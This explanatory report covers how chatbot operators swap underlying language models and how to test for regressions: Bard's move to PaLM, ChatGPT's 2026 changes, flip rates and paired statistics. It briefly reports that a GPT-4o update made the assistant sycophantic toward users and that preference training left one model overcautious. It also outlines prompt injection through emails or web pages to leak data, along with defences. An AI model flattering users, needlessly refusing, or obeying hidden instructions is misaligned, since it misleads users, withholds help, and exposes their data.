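# Upgrading a deployed chatbot to a larger underlying model: capability, behaviour and safety evaluation

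## What is replaced when a chatbot gets a new model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Bard is a product built around a language model, a neural network that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. The company that runs the chatbot adds standing instructions, search tools, filters and an interface. It can replace the model while keeping the chatbot's name and users' accounts. Google announced such a change for Bard in March 2023, and OpenAI changed the model behind the ordinary chat in ChatGPT in August, October and November 2026.

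When a chatbot gets a new model, its earlier safety test results may no longer hold, because the tests were run on the old model or on the product containing it. How far the results still hold depends on what changed, and companies' announcements are often vague about this. In this report, the underlying model means the trained language model that produces the answers, and the assistant means the whole deployed product, including the underlying model, instructions, tools, settings and protections.

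### The parts of an assistant

Developers make an underlying model in two stages. Pre-training fits the network to a very large body of text, which gives it language, general knowledge and much of its ability. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, adopt a certain manner and decline some requests. Both stages adjust the same numbers inside the network, called parameters, so an operator cannot transfer the old model's refusals and tone to the new one. The developer has to train the new model to produce them, and they may differ from the old model's even if the training data is much the same.

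The system prompt contains the operator's instructions to the model and is placed before every conversation. It may cover the assistant's name, its tone, the tools it can use and the subjects it should avoid. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, but it affects the model's behaviour less than training does. In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made the assistant sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and also edited the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's published report on the model's safety tests, notes that system prompts have a more limited effect on answers than changes in post-training. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy.

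Tools let the model do more than write. The model produces a request, such as to search the web or check a user's calendar, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Safeguards are protections outside the model's training, such as a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) that blocks an answer before the user sees it.

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey them and leak private data. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions and also restricts the assistant through software. Once the assistant has opened a connected service such as a mailbox, it can read only stored copies of web pages, so it cannot send anything out through a live page. This restriction still applies in full when the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on the model, but the new model's resistance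 to hidden instructions has to come from its own training.

Some assistants also have a router, which picks a model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand. An operator with a router can thus change what users experience without replacing any model, by changing the share of requests sent to each.

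An upgrade can also change reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. Reasoning models first write out a long internal chain of thought, and the setting controls how long it can be. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an August 2026 release that gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for this setting and began using a single model for both their instant and slower answers. The system card for that release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports safety tests run at the lowest settings in use, where the vast majority of conversations take place, and capability tests run at the highest, so each score applies to the model at a particular setting.

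Changing the model replaces only its parameters and everything they encode, including knowledge, skills, manner and the learned tendency to decline certain requests. The interface, saved chats, tools, system prompt and safeguards outside the model stay the same unless the operator changes them too. Only some of OpenAI's protections for teenagers are trained into the model. The company trained its August 2026 models to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes to be under 18, and it must repeat that work for each new model. Limits on sensitive content, break reminders and parental controls are part of the product, so they remain when the model is replaced.

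The parts of a chatbot that are kept may still work differently with the new model. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages priority over messages from outside developers, and developers' messages priority over those from users. It tests this by, for example, having a simulated user try to extract a secret from the system prompt. When GPT-5's fast model succeeded GPT-4o, OpenAI found that it did worse on these tests and promised a fix. If an operator had kept the same system prompt, it would have had less influence on the new model's answers.

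### What "larger" means

News reports often describe an upgrade as a move to a larger model, but "larger" can refer to at least three things: the number of parameters, the computation used in training, or the computation used for each answer. Engineers have a rule of thumb for networks that use all their parameters at every step. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and writing T tokens afterwards takes roughly 2 × N × T. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 5,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user never sees, uses as much computation as a model with 500 billion parameters that writes 1,000. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes total size an even weaker guide to the computation they use.

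OpenAI's recent models show that "larger" can mean different things. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, came out of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas. More training computation does not necessarily mean more parameters, since a developer can also use it to train on more text or to extend post-training. The "Pro" version of GPT-5 was the ordinary reasoning model, with the same parameters, set to run more computation in parallel for each answer.

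Developers used to publish parameter counts but now seldom do. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, hardware and training computation, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google announced PaLM 2 in four sizes. Ghahramani's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) listed them from smallest to largest as Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, without giving figures. The names of OpenAI's 2026 models rank them by price and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as the capable lower-cost option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest to run.

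A newer model need not be larger in any of these senses. Ghahramani, a vice president at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google's research had shown progress to be "not as simple as 'bigger is better'", and described PaLM 2 as more capable, faster and more efficient than its predecessors. Efficiency matters commercially because a developer pays for training once but for computation with every answer, and an assistant may receive hundreds of millions of questions a day.

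OpenAI's price list also supports this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Terra as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model, yet OpenAI told The Decoder that it was a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users had before (*OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). OpenAI's August system card reports that Luna beat GPT-5.5 Instant on all four health tests "despite its smaller size". This probably means smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant, though it could also mean smaller than Sol. If the first reading is right, the August upgrade gave free users a smaller model that did better, at least on those tests.

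### Bard's move from LaMDA to PaLM

The best-known upgrade to a "larger" model, that of Google's Bard, shows how vague the word "larger" can be. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 on a version of LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a model it had developed for conversation. Users immediately compared Bard with ChatGPT, and most comparisons favoured ChatGPT. At the end of the month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that Bard ran on a "lightweight and efficient version" of LaMDA, and he likened it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against real sports cars (The Decoder, *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*).

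Pichai then announced that Google would soon upgrade Bard to "some of our more capable PaLM models", perhaps by the time the episode appeared, according to NDTV's *Sundar Pichai Reveals Google Bard Is Getting An Upgrade*. He said the upgrade would improve reasoning and coding. PaLM (Pathways Language Model) was a general-purpose model that Google had presented the year before.

Pichai also said that Google had not started with a stronger model because it wanted to see what kinds of questions people would ask. 9to5Google's *Google updates Bard to better answer math and logic questions* quotes him as not wanting a stronger model in public use "before we can fully make sure we can handle it well". This is a loose safety argument, because in the remarks that the press quoted, he named no test that a stronger model would have to pass and no level of risk that would hold it back. The Decoder added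 another motive, that small models are cheaper to run.

The update was live by 31 March. Jack Krawczyk, the product manager for Bard, wrote that Google had improved Bard's mathematics and logic "by incorporating some of the advances we've developed in PaLM" and that coding would follow soon, as Search Engine Land reported in *Google updates Bard to improve math, logic responses*. Users saw no version number or other on-screen sign that the model had changed, as 9to5Google noted at the time.

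The sizes came from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *Google upgrades Bard with technology from its cutting-edge PaLM language model* (2023) compared LaMDA's 137 billion parameters with PaLM's 540 billion, which would make the new model nearly four times as large. NDTV wrote of "a larger PaLM model". But Pichai was quoted as saying "more capable", and he spoke of models in the plural. Google had also trained PaLM at 8 and 62 billion parameters, as Search Engine Land pointed out, and both of those versions are less than half the size of the full LaMDA. The old model's size is just as uncertain, because Bard had run on a lightweight LaMDA whose size Google did not give. Krawczyk's wording would even be consistent with Google using training methods or data from PaLM while keeping some other network in service.

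The familiar figures therefore compare two research models. It remains unknown which PaLM model answered Bard's users, how large it was, what post-training it had received and whether it handled every request. The sources support only the claim that Google changed Bard's underlying system at the end of March 2023, drew on PaLM to do it, and said that Bard's mathematics and logic had improved.

On 10 May 2023 Google introduced PaLM 2, and Ghahramani wrote that the new model was behind Bard's recent coding update and expansion into new languages. Within six weeks of the podcast, the coding ability that Pichai had promised from PaLM was running on PaLM's successor. Ghahramani did not say which of PaLM 2's four sizes Bard used.

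### ChatGPT's changes in 2026

OpenAI's changes are better documented, but they are harder to follow because ChatGPT no longer has one model at a time. It has a Chat tab for ordinary conversation, a part called Work for longer jobs such as spreadsheets and presentations, and Codex for programming. Each can run a different model, and within Chat the model also depends on the user's plan. The details of the August change come from OpenAI's announcement, and those of the October change come from its *ChatGPT release notes*. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* reported the November change.

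| Start of rollout, 2026 | Plans | New model in Chat | Models in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Plus, Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | July versions of GPT-5.6, unchanged |
| Same week | Free, Go | GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | as above |
| 7 October | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 models of September, unchanged |
| 8 October | Free, Go | GPT-6 Luna | as above |
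| 23 November | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, there since 17 November |

The August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been the default only since 5 May. The October change did not apply to subscribers who chose the Pro reasoning option, who stayed on GPT-6 Astra. The November model is a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI tuned for everyday conversation. OpenAI reported that it understood images and followed complicated instructions better than GPT-6. Paying users could still choose GPT-6 from a menu. Free and Go users stayed on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI had not yet told them when they would get the newer model.

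The October change shows why users' before-and-after impressions are hard to interpret. On the same day as the new model, OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT put diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements into an answer. GPT-6 could also begin to answer while still working and add findings later. Someone who liked ChatGPT better or worse on 8 October may have been reacting to the new layout, the new timing or the underlying model.

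Even when a developer publishes a model's name, the name may not identify the exact version in use. One name often covers several snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that can be called again unchanged. From 6 August, ChatGPT ran two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol at once, the July version in Work and Codex and the August version in Chat, and OpenAI distinguished them only by month. The same system card has separate results for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, its May update and its June update. On a deliberately hard set of prompts about gore, the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.604 for the original to 0.797 after the May update.

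GPT-6 Luna has a similar history. OpenAI first covered it in an appendix dated 22 September, and its *Deployment safety* page then lists an October update and a further one dated 29 October. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that OpenAI labelled the November model "GPT-6.2 (23 November version)". The date at least makes clear which snapshot the safety results describe.

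An update can matter as much as a new model even when the name stays the same. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. The addendum was published more than three weeks after the change. A researcher who tested "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" in September and again in mid-October would have tested two different versions under the same name.

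### Developers and companies that rent a model

OpenAI and Google upgrade their own chatbots with their own models. Many other companies rent the model behind their assistant. Their software sends each user's message to the model's developer through an API, an interface for programs, and receives an answer for a fee. The renting company typically writes its own standing instructions, which OpenAI calls the developer message, and adds its own tools and filters, while the model's developer keeps the parameters.

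This puts the developer and a renting company in very unequal positions when the model changes. The developer knows what went into the new model's training, can compare old and new on live traffic, and can go back to the earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It also chooses the date of the change. A renting company can test the new model only by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. If it does not like the results, it can rewrite its instructions, strengthen its filters or change supplier, but it cannot keep the old model once the developer withdraws it. Withdrawal can come quickly. KultureGeek's *GPT-6.2 devient disponible dans ChatGPT après Work et Codex* gives 23 December 2026 as the day GPT-5.6 Sol leaves ChatGPT, less than five months after the August version appeared. That date applies to ChatGPT's own users, and a developer can set a different one for companies that use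 the API.

The model a company rents can also change without the company doing anything. Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows* reported that when GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May 2026, OpenAI offered it through the API as "chat-latest". A name like this refers to whichever chat model is current, so software that calls it gets the new model as soon as OpenAI redirects the name, even if the company hasn't tested it. Calling a dated snapshot prevents this for as long as the snapshot remains available.

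Users sometimes reach a chatbot through another company's product. Apple, for example, built ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices. On the day GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model, MacRumors could not say when Apple's version would switch (*ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade*, 2026).

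## Comparing the old and the new model on the same inputs

A company that rents a model can judge a new one only by its outputs, and developers also learn much about their own upgrades this way. The usual method is to give both models the same inputs and compare their answers one by one before the new model serves real users. This takes longer than comparing average scores, but it shows which questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which can happen even when the average rises. Existing users are the most likely to notice these new errors.

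### Freezing the old assistant

Testers first need to freeze a baseline, which includes the old snapshot and everything else that affects its answers: the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the tools and the documents they return, the limit on answer length, and the harness (the software that runs the test and scores the results). If another AI model grades the answers, testers should freeze that model too, since a stricter grader could make the new assistant look worse than the old one. They have to do all this while the old snapshot is still available, because after its withdrawal they can use its saved answers but can't ask it new questions.

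The same request can run with different settings on the new model because the defaults may have changed. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, a set of instructions for a coding assistant that updates a customer's software, lists defaults among the main hazards. When a request didn't specify a reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 commonly used none, whereas GPT-5.6 uses "medium". A company that changed only the model's name would be comparing an old model that answers at once with a new one that reasons first. It could not tell how much of any gain came from the new parameters and how much from the extra computation. OpenAI therefore tells customers to find out what effort the old model was using and keep it for the new model's first run.

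Anthropic gives similar advice to customers moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Customers who ran a task without a reasoning phase on Opus 4.8 need to switch that phase off explicitly on Opus 5 if they want the old behaviour. Reasoning also counts towards the limit on output length, so a limit that was generous for Opus 4.8 may cut off an answer from Opus 5.

Some of the old model's settings have no equivalent in the new one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends "low" as the nearest substitute. When reasoning is on, customers must also remove the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports from Google's documentation that two of its recent models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, still accept a temperature setting but ignore it. With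 these models, testers can no longer set the temperature to zero to get nearly the same answer every time, so they have to measure how much the answers vary.

Running the old snapshot twice on the whole test set, with identical settings, shows how much its results vary by chance. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, the second run misses 15 that the first got right and correctly answers 15 that the first missed. If the new model misses 40 that the first run got right, about 25 of those losses are beyond what chance would produce. This estimate is approximate because the new model's answers may vary more or less between runs than the old model's, so it helps to run the new model twice as well. With ten runs of each, testers can distinguish questions that the old model always got right and the new one usually misses from questions that both get right about half the time.

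### Choosing the questions and setting the limits

A good test set has two parts. The larger part is a random sample of real use, from which the operator has removed names, account numbers and anything else that could identify a person. The other part consists of known failures: complaints, past incidents and cases that earlier versions got wrong.

A sample of past use tends to understate the new model's gain, because people stop asking a chatbot for things it does badly, so the sample contains few of the tasks where a better model would help most. Known failures overstate the gain. The operator picked them because the old model got them wrong, so the new model can hardly do worse on them. Some of those failures were also bad luck, so even the old model would seem to improve if someone ran it on them again. Testers should therefore report results for the two parts separately and never average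 them.

The operator should also decide, before anyone sees a result, how much loss in each category would block the change. A bank might accept losing 3 in 100 correct answers about general products and 1 in 100 about fees, but none in a set of cases where a wrong answer would reveal someone's account details. If staff set these limits afterwards, they will be under pressure to explain away losses, particularly once a launch date is fixed. They may also mistake chance differences for real ones. With 20 independent categories and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one category will show a "significant" change when nothing has changed. A team that chooses which categories to emphasise after seeing the results could use such differences to justify either approving or blocking the change.

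Categories with few test cases can't support strict limits on the rate of lost answers. If the new model loses none of 50 formerly correct answers, the true rate of loss could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a loss of more than 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a failure. An operator that particularly cares about a rare kind of request will have to write extra test cases for it, because a random sample will not contain enough.

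Besides correctness, OpenAI's list of things to compare when moving to GPT-5.6 includes whether the output still fits the format the customer's software expects, whether the model picks the right tool, how long users wait, and the cost per successful task. A limit on cost per successful task is more informative than one on price per token, since a model with cheaper tokens may write many more of them.

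### Old prompt first, then an adapted one

The new model's first run should use the old system prompt. OpenAI's sequence of comparisons starts with the old model, prompt and settings. The customer then runs the new model with the same prompt and the same effective reasoning effort, and runs it again with the effort one step lower. The customer changes the prompt only after these runs, making the smallest edit that fixes a failure seen in them, and tests new optional features separately at the end.

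The run with the old prompt shows what would happen if the operator replaced only the model. It isn't a fair test of what the new model can do, because the operator may have spent months adjusting that prompt to suit the old one. An instruction that corrected a weakness in the old model may cause a new problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question instead of making an assumption, and more sensitive to instructions in the files it can read. A prompt that repeatedly tells the model to check before acting might have been harmless with an older model, but could make Astra stop halfway through a task.

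Running the new model with an adapted prompt comes closer to what users would get. If an answer that was lost under the old prompt comes back under the adapted one, the operator can fix the problem with instructions. If it stays lost after a reasonable attempt, the operator has to accept the loss, add a safeguard or tool to address it, or choose another model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* lists signs that a prompt needs work, such as answers that have become too long or too dense to scan. OpenAI advises keeping edits small in both upgrade guides, and its GPT-5.6 guide explains that nobody can tell what caused a regression after a complete rewrite.

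Google tells customers that most applications need few changes to move to the latest Gemini model, but that it is hard to predict without testing which prompts will need adjusting.

OpenAI's sequence leaves out one useful run, the old model with the adapted prompt. Without it, an operator could credit the new model with an improvement that came from better instructions. If the old model improves just as much with the new prompt, the gain didn't require an upgrade. The operator should also adapt the prompt on one part of the test set and measure the result on another, because repeated edits can fit a prompt to the questions it was tested on.

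### Counting what changes

When two models answer the same question, there are four possible outcomes. Both are right, both are wrong, the old model alone is right, or the new model alone is right. Researchers call the third outcome a negative flip and the fourth a positive flip. Suppose 1,000 questions come out like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
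| **Old model wrong** | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, a net gain of 50 questions. The new model correctly answers 90 questions that the old model got wrong (positive flips) and incorrectly answers 40 that the old model got right (negative flips). A user who relied on the old model's 800 correct answers would therefore find that 5 per cent of them are now wrong.

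Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) divide the negative flips by all items, which gives 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by only the items that the old model got right, which gives 40 in 800, or 5 per cent. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts the cases in which a grader prefers the earlier model's answer. It doesn't state a denominator explicitly, but its win and loss rates add up to less than 100 per cent, so they may be shares of all prompts, with ties counted in neither rate.

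The two versions of the flip rate are close when the old model was mostly right, as in the example, but can be very far apart when it was mostly wrong. If the old model got 10 per cent of questions right and the new model gets half of those wrong, the flip rate is 5 per cent over all items and 50 per cent over the items the old model got right. The rate over all items measures how much of the assistant's work gets worse. The rate over formerly right items is closer to what a user wants to know, which is the chance that something that worked before will stop working.

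### How sure the gain is

The 1,000 questions are a sample of everything that users might ask, so the gain of 5 points is an estimate. To find its margin of error, give each question a score of +1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is (90 − 40)/1,000 = 0.05. The average of the squared scores is (90 + 40)/1,000 = 0.13, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

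0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275

The standard error of the average is the square root of this variance divided by the number of questions:

√(0.1275/1,000) ≈ 0.0113, or about 1.1 points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true gain probably lies between about 2.8 and 7.2 points.

This calculation is called paired because it uses both models' results on each question. Someone who knew only the two accuracies, 80 and 85 per cent, would have to treat them as results from separate sets of 1,000 questions. The standard error would then be

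√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15/1,000) ≈ 0.0170, or about 1.7 points,

and the interval would run from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. The paired figure is smaller because the two models tend to find the same questions easy and the same questions hard, and comparing them question by question removes that shared variation. To get the same precision without pairing, testers would need about 2,250 questions for each model.

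A related calculation, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, tests whether the two models could be equally accurate. It ignores the 870 questions where both were right or both were wrong. If the models were equally good, the other 130 should split about evenly, with 65 favouring each model. McNemar's statistic measures how far the real split departs from that:

(90 − 40)²/(90 + 40) = 2,500/130 ≈ 19.2

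A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 19.2 or higher less than once in 50,000 times, so the new model is almost certainly more accurate on this kind of question.

Neither result shows that the 40 losses are acceptable, because both concern only the difference between gains and losses. They also don't remove chance variation from the 40. Random changes between runs flip answers in both directions and largely cancel out in the net gain, but every random negative flip still adds to the count of losses. The double run of the old model therefore matters for the flip rate even when the overall gain is beyond doubt. The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If 1,000 questions come from 200 conversations, testers should first average the results within each conversation, or the interval will probably be too narrow.

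A clear overall gain can also come with a serious loss in one category. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 questions concern doses of medicine, and that the old model gets 8 of these right that the new model gets wrong, while the new model gets 2 right that the old model gets wrong. That is a net loss of 6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of about 12 points to almost no change. McNemar's statistic is 3.6, just short of the usual threshold, but this doesn't show that performance is unchanged. A limit set in advance should require evidence that the loss is small, and this result doesn't provide it.

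### What earlier updates lost

Echterhoff and colleagues measured flips in four updates of open models that are now several generations old. They compared Llama 1 with Llama 2, versions 1.3 and 1.5 of Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama), and two successive updates of Microsoft's small Phi models. For each task, they trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each model, using the same procedure for the old and new versions. The tasks were choosing a sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and summarising chats (SAMSum).

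The table gives their results for two of the tasks. The last column shows the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong, which is their flip rate divided by the old model's accuracy.

| Task and update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips, share of all items | Negative flips, share of formerly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
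| HellaSwag, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| GSM8K, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 changed accuracy on HellaSwag by less than 0.2 percentage points, but about one answer in five changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Almost equal numbers changed each way, so an operator who compared only the averages would have missed them.

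Echterhoff and colleagues found that updates with smaller overall gains came with more negative flips. This is partly arithmetic. The gain in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, so if a fixed share of answers changes, then

negative flips = (share changed − gain)/2.

In the 1,000-question example, that is (13 − 5)/2 = 4 per cent. A large gain leaves less room for losses, and a perfect new model could have none. When two models are about equally accurate, their averages don't limit how much they disagree. The pattern has exceptions. On PIQA, the Phi update that gained 16 points lost more answers than the one that gained 4.

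The pattern also depends on the denominator. Phi 1 got only about 45 of the 1,319 mathematics problems right, and its successor missed more than half of those. This update had the lowest flip rate of the four on that task by the first definition and the highest by the second. Many of Phi 1's few successes may have been luck, so the second figure probably exaggerates what users would have lost. Sheng and Lu's newer results are similar. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, five updates changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +14.2 points, yet the share of formerly right answers lost stayed between 25 and 29 per cent. A big improvement in average accuracy therefore may not protect the answers that users already rely on.

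Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to recover lost answers with what they called compatibility training. They trained the new model's adapter further, pulling it towards the new model's probabilities wherever it predicted the next token correctly and towards the old model's wherever it did not. For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of items and raised accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from both models, though the further training may also have helped.

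The method worked best when the two models were about equally accurate. For the Phi updates on the two multiple-choice tasks it made little difference, and in one case negative flips rose slightly. In mathematics it cut flips by 2 to 29 per cent, but accuracy fell by 3 points when the old model was the very weak Phi 1, which was usually wrong and therefore a poor guide. Schumann and colleagues had earlier reduced flips in text classifiers by averaging the parameters of the old and new versions, which requires two networks of the same design. Both methods need access to the model's parameters, so a company renting a closed model can't use either.

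### Losses from post-training

A developer can cause negative flips without switching to a new pre-trained network. Zhu and colleagues took models that already followed instructions and compared their answers before and after preference training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer.

Graders often preferred the earlier version. In one experiment, which used general preference data and a training method called direct preference optimisation, a specialised scoring model judged 56 per cent of the new answers worse than the old ones. The share was 40 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 24 per cent for Llama 3 70B. All three compared the same models on the same prompts, so testers who changed graders between two runs could see a difference of that size with no change in the assistant.

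The same training reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 39.9 to 5.5 per cent, although the preference data was meant to improve the model generally. Zhu and colleagues also describe a model that became too cautious. Before the training, it answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list of examples, but afterwards it avoided a direct answer. A test set containing only dangerous requests would not have revealed this loss.

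Their remedy, FlipGuard, adds a training penalty only where the new version seems to be doing worse than the old one. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it reduced the flip rate in the experiment above from 40 to 32 per cent. It also brought GSM8K accuracy back up to 24.7 per cent, still well short of the 39.9 per cent the model had scored before preference training.

Open-ended answers are harder to compare because almost any two differ a little in quality. For the chat summaries, Echterhoff and colleagues counted any drop in word overlap with a reference summary as a loss, however small. In three of the four updates, about half of the summaries counted as worse, which is roughly what one would expect if the old and new models were equally good. Zhu and colleagues ignored differences of less than 0.1 when they used a scoring model. Testers need a similar minimum difference, which they can base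 on how much the old model's scores vary between its two runs.

### Predicting which answers will be lost

If an operator could tell in advance which answers an upgrade would make worse, it could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested whether any measurement taken while the models are answering can identify these answers. They studied five updates within four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They added the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems.

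The simplest signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Other signals compared the two models. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable a piece of text is under one model than under the other. One might expect an update to be more likely to make a correct answer wrong the more it changes the model's behaviour on that question.

Sheng and Lu took the questions that the old model had got right and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which ones the new model would get wrong, using only the new model's confidence. They then added one other signal and checked whether the predictions improved on held-out questions. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen question the new model got wrong has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one it got right, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

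No signal worked on every test. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and most of the other signals added little. On the harder mathematics test, confidence scored only 0.57 to 0.68. Likelihood drift raised that score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. Likelihood drift helped most often on programming, but one of the two programming sets had only 10 to 17 lost answers to predict per update, so its results for individual updates are unreliable. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one.

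These scores also depend on knowing which of the old model's answers were right, which is usually unknown in deployment. When Sheng and Lu removed that information, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to about 0.6, not much better than guessing. Scores for some comparisons between models fell less. For one programming update, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

They then simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests, a share fixed in advance, back to the old model. On a programming test, this recovered 31 per cent of the answers lost in the update to Llama 3.1 but left overall accuracy unchanged, because the old model got other questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The only clear net gain was 1.8 points, for the Gemma update on a test of 164 programming problems, where the method recovered 5 of the 17 lost answers (29 per cent).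 Sheng and Lu picked the signal for each case after seeing the results, so a real operator would probably do worse.

For most chatbots the idea isn't practical yet. The operator would have to keep paying for the old model, and could do so only until its developer withdrew it. Computing most of the signals requires access to the model's internals or its detailed probabilities. OpenAI doesn't return token probabilities from GPT-6 when reasoning is on, so customers can't compute even the simple confidence measure. Sheng and Lu also left out models that reason before they answer, which now include most leading models.

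Comparing the two models' answers directly takes less work. If both models give the same answer, there can't be a flip, whatever the right answer is. An operator without an answer key can start by having people read only the cases where the models disagree.

### Which flips matter

Losing a correct answer matters most when someone depends on it. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that suddenly fails on a request it has always understood. The user notices that at once, but notices better accuracy across many other requests only gradually. One flip in a request that thousands of people make every morning can do more harm than 40 flips in rarely asked trivia questions. Testers should therefore weight each flip by how often the request occurs and how much damage a wrong answer would do.

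The flip rate misses some changes that matter. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users learn to work around a model's mistakes. An accountant who knows that the assistant always leaves tax out of a total can add it back. If the new model includes the tax but gets the total wrong for another reason, both answers count as wrong and the flip rate doesn't change, but the accountant's correction now counts the tax twice. In the 1,000-question example, changes like this would be hidden among the 110 questions that both models got wrong.

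Other flips mean very little. On GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question, the older models in Sheng and Lu's study got 28 to 33 per cent right, where random guessing would give 25. Of the questions the older models got right, their successors got 29 to 47 per cent wrong. Many of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which users could not have relied on anyway.

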